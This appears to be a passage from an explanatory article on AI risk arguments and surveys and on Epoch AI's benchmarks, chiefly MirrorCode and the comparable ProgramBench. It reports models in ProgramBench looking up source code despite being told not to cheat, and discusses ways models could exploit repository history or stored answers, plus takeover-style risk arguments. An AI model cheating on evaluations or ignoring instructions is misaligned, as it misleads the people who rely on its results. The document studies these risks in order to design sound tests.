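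Adamczewski would still encourage a machine learning researcher who cares about the long-term future to work on alignment, but he would not urge a biologist already drawn to preventing pandemics to switch. He also thinks society spends far too little on AI safety, noting that the animated film *The Boss Baby* cost more than anyone had ever spent on AI safety and governance research aimed at the long term.

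### Attempts to collect people's reasons

Earlier surveys mostly asked how likely a catastrophe was. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes one from 2012 to 2014 in which people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance at about 20 percent, and technical researchers put it at about 7 percent. Clarke and colleagues instead asked researchers to suppose AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how it probably happened. They cite Adamczewski, Ngo and Garfinkel on the lack of detail in the newer arguments.

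The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of five scenarios: Bostrom's single system, the two halves of *What failure looks like*, war, and misuse. "Other scenarios" received 20 percent, and most of the ones respondents described had no public write-up. Respondents disagreed sharply, with every scenario getting 70 percent or more from at least one person, but their median confidence was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

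These answers show what researchers fear, but not whether that fear is why they chose their work. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 1 percent likely could give the same answers as someone who thinks it is 50 percent likely. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* also did not try to find out which interventions people favoured, as its authors explained in the discussion.

AI Impacts came closer with its list of ten arguments, which asks readers whether they find each one compelling.

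| Argument | Main claim | One counterargument |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | Capable AI systems with bad goals gain control | Competence may not beat every other kind of power |
| Second species | AI will dominate humans as humans dominate animals | Elephants are cleverer than beetles but don't clearly dominate them |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People leave most decisions to more competent AI | Superior software hasn't generally disempowered its users |
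| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for human choice | AI may help people take part faster |
| Human non-alignment | AI helps some people create futures that others would find catastrophic | This applies to anything that empowers people |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up and spreads dangerous technologies | People may not use them |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand how their systems work | People have long improved biological products without fully understanding them |
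| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies harmful competition | Its effect on competition is unclear |
| Large impacts | Very large effects make large risks more likely | Electricity has large effects too |
| Expert opinion | Experts often give extinction or similar loss of power a 0.4 to 5 percent chance | They have no proven skill at such long-range forecasts |

None of the ten arguments has a sudden jump as a stated premise. The argument from speed needs very rapid change, but that change could be smooth. The list therefore fits Adamczewski's claim that the case for AI risk no longer depends on a jump. However, one reader who was worried about AI said that none of the ten arguments explained that worry. One of the reader's own reasons was that AI might improve itself and cross a threshold, which is close to the older argument.

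The polls are hard to interpret. One reader thought the question asked how much each argument should change their estimate of the risk, while its author meant how likely catastrophe would seem to someone who had seen only that argument. On the AI Impacts blog, another reader complained that the polls did not distinguish a possible catastrophe from a likely one. People who think a jump is unlikely but worth preparing for would need that distinction to answer properly. AI Impacts also lists people who have discussed each argument favourably, but Christiano, Bostrom and Ngo each appear under more than one, so the lists don't show which argument influences them most.

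Identifying a crux would require asking researchers whether they would change their work if they became convinced that a jump was very unlikely. Neither Clarke and colleagues' survey nor AI Impacts' polls included that question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that data were still lacking on which safety arguments experts find most plausible. Many of the AI experts in its survey had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, so they may need to hear the arguments before they can say which one would change their minds.

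## Measuring what AI can do: Adamczewski's work at Epoch AI

Telling whether AI progresses smoothly or in jumps depends partly on measuring what it can do, which is Adamczewski's job. He is a senior research engineer at Epoch AI, where he first built the system that runs existing benchmarks and now develops new ones. In an Epoch AI post, he says he set up the organization's evaluations "from scratch as the sole engineer" over nine months.

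### The Benchmarking Hub and SWE-bench

The results appear on the Benchmarking Hub, a public database that Epoch AI opened in November 2024 and overhauled in February 2025. According to Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), the main change is that the hub now keeps every prompt, answer and score as well as each model's average. Anyone who doubts a result can read what the model wrote. Visitors must first pass a bot check, because the questions would lose their value if they leaked into models' training data.

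SWE-bench was one of the more awkward benchmarks to run. It consists of 2,294 problems that people reported in 12 popular Python projects. The AI gets the project's code from just before a programmer fixed the problem, and its fix must pass the same tests as the programmer's. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that people have checked.

Each problem needs its own Docker image, which packages the code with the other software required to run it. Epoch AI runs its tests on temporary cloud machines, so without a store of ready-made images it would have to rebuild them all for every test. Building them is slow, and the resulting images can vary because each build downloads whatever software versions are available that day. Adamczewski built 2,290 of the images and published them for anyone to use.

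He also made the images much smaller. An image is a stack of layers, and images that share a layer need only one stored copy of it. The web framework Django accounts for 850 of the problems, and their images are built on 12 shared sets of lower layers. The top layer differs for each problem, and in the original design it held a full copy of Django's code and history. In the example Adamczewski analyzed, this layer was 330 MB, of which 291 MB was history. He moved the copying step into the shared layers, which left 40 MB in the top layer. If every Django image were like this one, the total would fall from about 280 GB to about 38 GB.

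With similar changes elsewhere, the whole collection shrank from 684 to 67 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte), and the Verified set from 189 to 30 GiB. Epoch AI could then run the Verified set in 62 to 73 minutes on one large machine, or about 8 seconds per problem. Another team had reported 10 minutes per problem, though Adamczewski notes that that team's machines were probably less powerful.

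While doing this, he noticed a possible way for models to cheat. The images included each project's history, so a model might be able to recover later versions of the code, which contained the fix. He thought this was unlikely to be a problem with the models of the time but could become one.

### How a MirrorCode task works

Adamczewski had more freedom to prevent cheating in *MirrorCode*, a benchmark he wrote with David Owen and David Rein. Epoch AI developed it with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In each task, an AI rebuilds an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include basic Unix utilities, interpreters for programming languages, and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics. The benchmark supports six languages for the AI's version.

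Adamczewski chose this kind of task because its difficulty can grow almost without limit. Command-line programs, which people use by typing commands and reading the text output, can be as short as a few dozen lines of code, while the largest software projects have tens of millions.

The AI starts with the program's documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It has no internet access. Suppose the program is dirname, a simple utility that removes the last part of a file's address, so that "/home/ana/notes.txt" becomes "/home/ana". If the documentation doesn't make clear what happens when an address ends in a slash, the AI can run the original program on such an address and see what it prints. It then writes its own version, deciding how to organise the code. It can run the example tests any number of times before it submits.

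To score the result, Epoch AI copies the AI's code into a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program. Otherwise the AI could submit a few lines that pass every command on to the original. Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and the AI's version must print exactly the same text as the original in every one. On average, Epoch AI hides 34 percent of the tests from the AI until scoring.

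Epoch AI uses hidden tests because an AI could pass all the visible ones by storing a list of the right answers. If Epoch AI graded each program by the share of tests passed, such a list would score about 66 percent. But a program must pass every test to count, so the list scores zero. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat if they could, and none succeeded.

This rule makes scores harder to interpret as a measure of progress. Suppose an AI's program has a 99.9 percent chance of passing each of 2,001 tests, independently of the others. It would pass them all only about 14 percent of the time. If the chance on each test were 99.99 percent, that would rise to about 82 percent. Real failures tend to come in groups, so the effect would be weaker in practice. Still, a small, gradual improvement in reliability could cause a sudden rise in MirrorCode scores, so such a rise would be poor evidence of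 a discontinuity.

### The June 2026 results

Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest when the full benchmark came out, solving 56 percent of the tasks, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that GPT-5.5 came second.

The best-known result is Opus 4.7's version of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The model worked for 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks. It says the model "solved" the task, but adds in a footnote that the best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing one that involved a rarely used command for changing date annotations. Under MirrorCode's own rule that is a failure, though the program would be excellent for most purposes.

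On one of the largest tasks, an AI worked for 19 days without human help, and the run cost $2,600. Epoch AI mentions this run to show how much effort it allows. Many other programming benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks, so a low score on them may show only that the model reached the spending limit.

Epoch AI also keeps a leaderboard for newer models, but its scores are not directly comparable with those in the MirrorCode paper because the rules are different.

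| | Paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | The 15 medium and large ones |
| Languages for the AI's version | All six for small and medium programs | Two, usually Go and Ada |
| Budget per attempt | 1 billion tokens, except on large programs | 10 billion tokens |
| Time limit | None | 7 days |

Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Dropping the small programs should lower a model's score, while the larger budget should raise it on medium programs. The time limit would have stopped the 19-day run about a third of the way through. A higher or lower score on the leaderboard than Opus 4.7 got in the paper would not necessarily mean that a model is better or worse.

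MirrorCode has not reached saturation, the point at which the best systems score too high for a benchmark to distinguish them. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 466* in July that AI systems still couldn't solve the hardest tasks, and Epoch AI describes the benchmark on its own page as not fully solved.

### What a MirrorCode score leaves out

The programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the original code during training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that the models had memorized them. The models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorization isn't necessary for success and doesn't guarantee it. Epoch AI says it can't rule out that memorization helps.

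The human times are much less reliable than the AI ones. In May 2026, Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that the human times were guesses and that the team had no data on how long people take. He called his own estimate for another program of about gotree's size "extremely speculative". If a week of work is 40 hours, the range for gotree means the AI was between 6 and 49 times as fast as a person. That assumes the person would finish, and an engineer who tried some MirrorCode tasks by hand didn't recall ever getting a perfect score.

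The most important limit of MirrorCode is that its tasks are unusually precise. A programmer at work often has to find out what a customer wants, and the customer may not know. In MirrorCode, the original program defines exactly what is required. Adamczewski thinks AI systems can keep going for so long because this precision always gives them a good idea of how much is left to do. His conclusion applies to software that has an exact specification, which is a small part of what programmers write.

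The tests also don't measure whether anyone could maintain the code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and found that AI agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but that nobody could easily use as it stood, because it lacked adequate tests of its own, broke formatting rules or was of poor general quality. Later agents may do better, but MirrorCode would not show the improvement.

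A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter also objected that most of the programs are collections of small standard functions, which an AI can write one at a time. This seems partly right about gotree, which has 40-odd commands. It is less convincing for an interpreter, where the parts depend on one another and an early design mistake can spoil everything that follows.

### A similar benchmark with very different results

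In the month before MirrorCode's full release, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, published *ProgramBench*, a benchmark built on the same idea. They gave nine models a program and its documentation, without the source code or internet access, and told them to rebuild it. No model fully solved any of the 200 tasks. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95 percent of the tests on 3 percent of the tasks.

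That finding soon went out of date. On 12 May, six days after the paper's date, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had solved a first task. But one task in 200 is 0.5 percent, still far below 56 percent.

Program size doesn't explain the difference. ProgramBench includes some enormous programs, such as the video tool FFmpeg, but its median program has 8,635 lines of code, about half as many as gotree, and its smallest has 212.

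Effort explains more of it. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on each ProgramBench task, against $251 on gotree. ProgramBench allowed 6 hours and 1,000 steps, but the model made only 93 calls on average and usually stopped long before reaching either limit. A likely reason is that ProgramBench hides all its tests, while MirrorCode has visible tests that a model can run to check whether its program is finished.

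ProgramBench's tests may also be less fair. An AI agent wrote them while looking at the source code, which the model taking the test never sees. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used a command missing from the documentation. A critic later reported two such commands in the tests for seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences. Failing a test is weak evidence about a model's ability if the test depends on a command the model has no reasonable way to discover. MirrorCode's developers put more manual work into checking that their tasks were possible, which is easier with 25 programs than with 200.

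Two other ProgramBench experiments bear on MirrorCode. In one, Yang and colleagues made models write in a different programming language from the original, so that they couldn't repeat memorized code. The two Opus models did noticeably worse, but all three GPT models improved. The Opus models may have been relying on memorized code, or the new language may have suited them less.

In the other experiment, they allowed internet access but told the models not to cheat. A panel of AI judges flagged cheating on 20 to 36 percent of tasks for the three stronger models tested, usually because the model had looked up the source code. The judges often disagreed, so the exact rates are doubtful, but the results are still a good reason to keep models offline, as MirrorCode does.

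### The gap between scores and effects

On the podcast, Adamczewski was more worried than his colleague Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, that a high score can mean little outside the test. His main example was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that people can't answer just by searching the web. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would handle such questions, he would have expected much larger effects on the economy and society than he saw when models were getting about half of them right.

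He accepts some of the blame, saying "I was naive" about benchmarks, but he suspects the problem is more general. Designers keep trying to capture some broad ability in a test, and AI then does well on the test without being as useful as they expected. Long, messy tasks may lose something essential when designers make them easy to score.

Burnham replied that people have always expected too much. A good GPQA score shows that a model can answer questions like those in GPQA, and people have to work out for themselves how much that would help a scientist. He also thinks the effects of AI have been large, since companies have invested huge sums in it and their growing revenue shows that customers find it useful.

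Burnham's rule is safe, but it doesn't define what counts as a similar task, and Adamczewski pressed him on this. He mentioned GDPval, a set of office tasks that OpenAI presented as an early indicator of automation. Scores rose, but he saw no matching change in productivity statistics. Burnham answered that the tasks are self-contained and come with all the documents needed, so success on them should change how people work rather than replace workers. He compared this to software engineering, where programmers now delegate much of their coding to AI but still have jobs.

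A test from November 2026 supports Adamczewski's caution. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is one small organisation's standard, and a model that fell short of it could still save staff a great deal of time.

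Both men think benchmarks are still useful despite the gap. Adamczewski expects people to keep wanting a quick way to compare models, despite the flaws, and says an unsaturated benchmark would be very valuable if all the others were saturated. Burnham thinks this is close to a golden age for benchmarks, because more capable models give researchers more to find out.

They also discussed ways to test work that a computer can't check. Human grading used to cost too much for benchmarks with a thousand questions, but Adamczewski thinks it could make sense for a single large project that already costs tens of thousands of dollars to run. He suggested that scientific journals might let reviewers spend 5 or 10 percent of their time on papers by AI, perhaps with AI companies paying for it.

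### Artificial general intelligence and forecasts

The host asked whether a benchmark could show that AI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as the ability to do everything, or almost everything, that humans can do. Adamczewski doesn't find the term very useful. AI systems are much better at some things than others, and they could transform the economy while still being bad at many tasks. He would prefer to identify the abilities that matter most and test those.

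Burnham thought the question still made some sense. One could in principle combine a very large number of benchmarks, though it would be expensive. He was more interested in whether success at one task predicts success at an unrelated one, as it does to some extent in people. A researcher might, for example, test how well a model plays a newly released video game. Adamczewski doubted that the result would help much in predicting how the same model would do as a temporary office worker. Burnham suggested keeping secret tests of both and checking whether scores on them rose together, but admitted that a developer might happen to train its model on something very similar to one of the tests.

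Adamczewski was even more reluctant to make forecasts. He had planned MirrorCode as a very hard benchmark, but AI could already do many of the early tasks before its release. When the host asked whether there was plenty of room to make it harder, he said he didn't want to make strong predictions. He said he cared more about describing what AI can do now than about when the benchmark would be saturated. It seemed crazy to him that AI could rebuild the largest software projects ever made, which took hundreds of people many years, but after the results so far he was no longer sure it couldn't.

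His best guess was that with a larger budget AI would be able to rebuild everything up to about 100,000 lines of code, but he was very uncertain and gave no date. When pressed, he also guessed that AI tools had doubled the speed of his own work on benchmarks, though he pointed out that people are bad at estimating this. Burnham made a bolder forecast in the conversation. He thought AI might be able to build a whole benchmark on request in six months to three years, and leaned toward the later end.

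Adamczewski wants to know how much of AI research consists of tasks like those in MirrorCode, which have a clear goal and quick feedback. If a large part does, systems that are good at such tasks could speed up the development of their successors, which is Christiano's biggest short-term worry now. Adamczewski was puzzled by RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that also have clear goals and quick feedback. He thought AI had not surpassed people on all of them, though he said he needed to check this, and he wanted to find out why.
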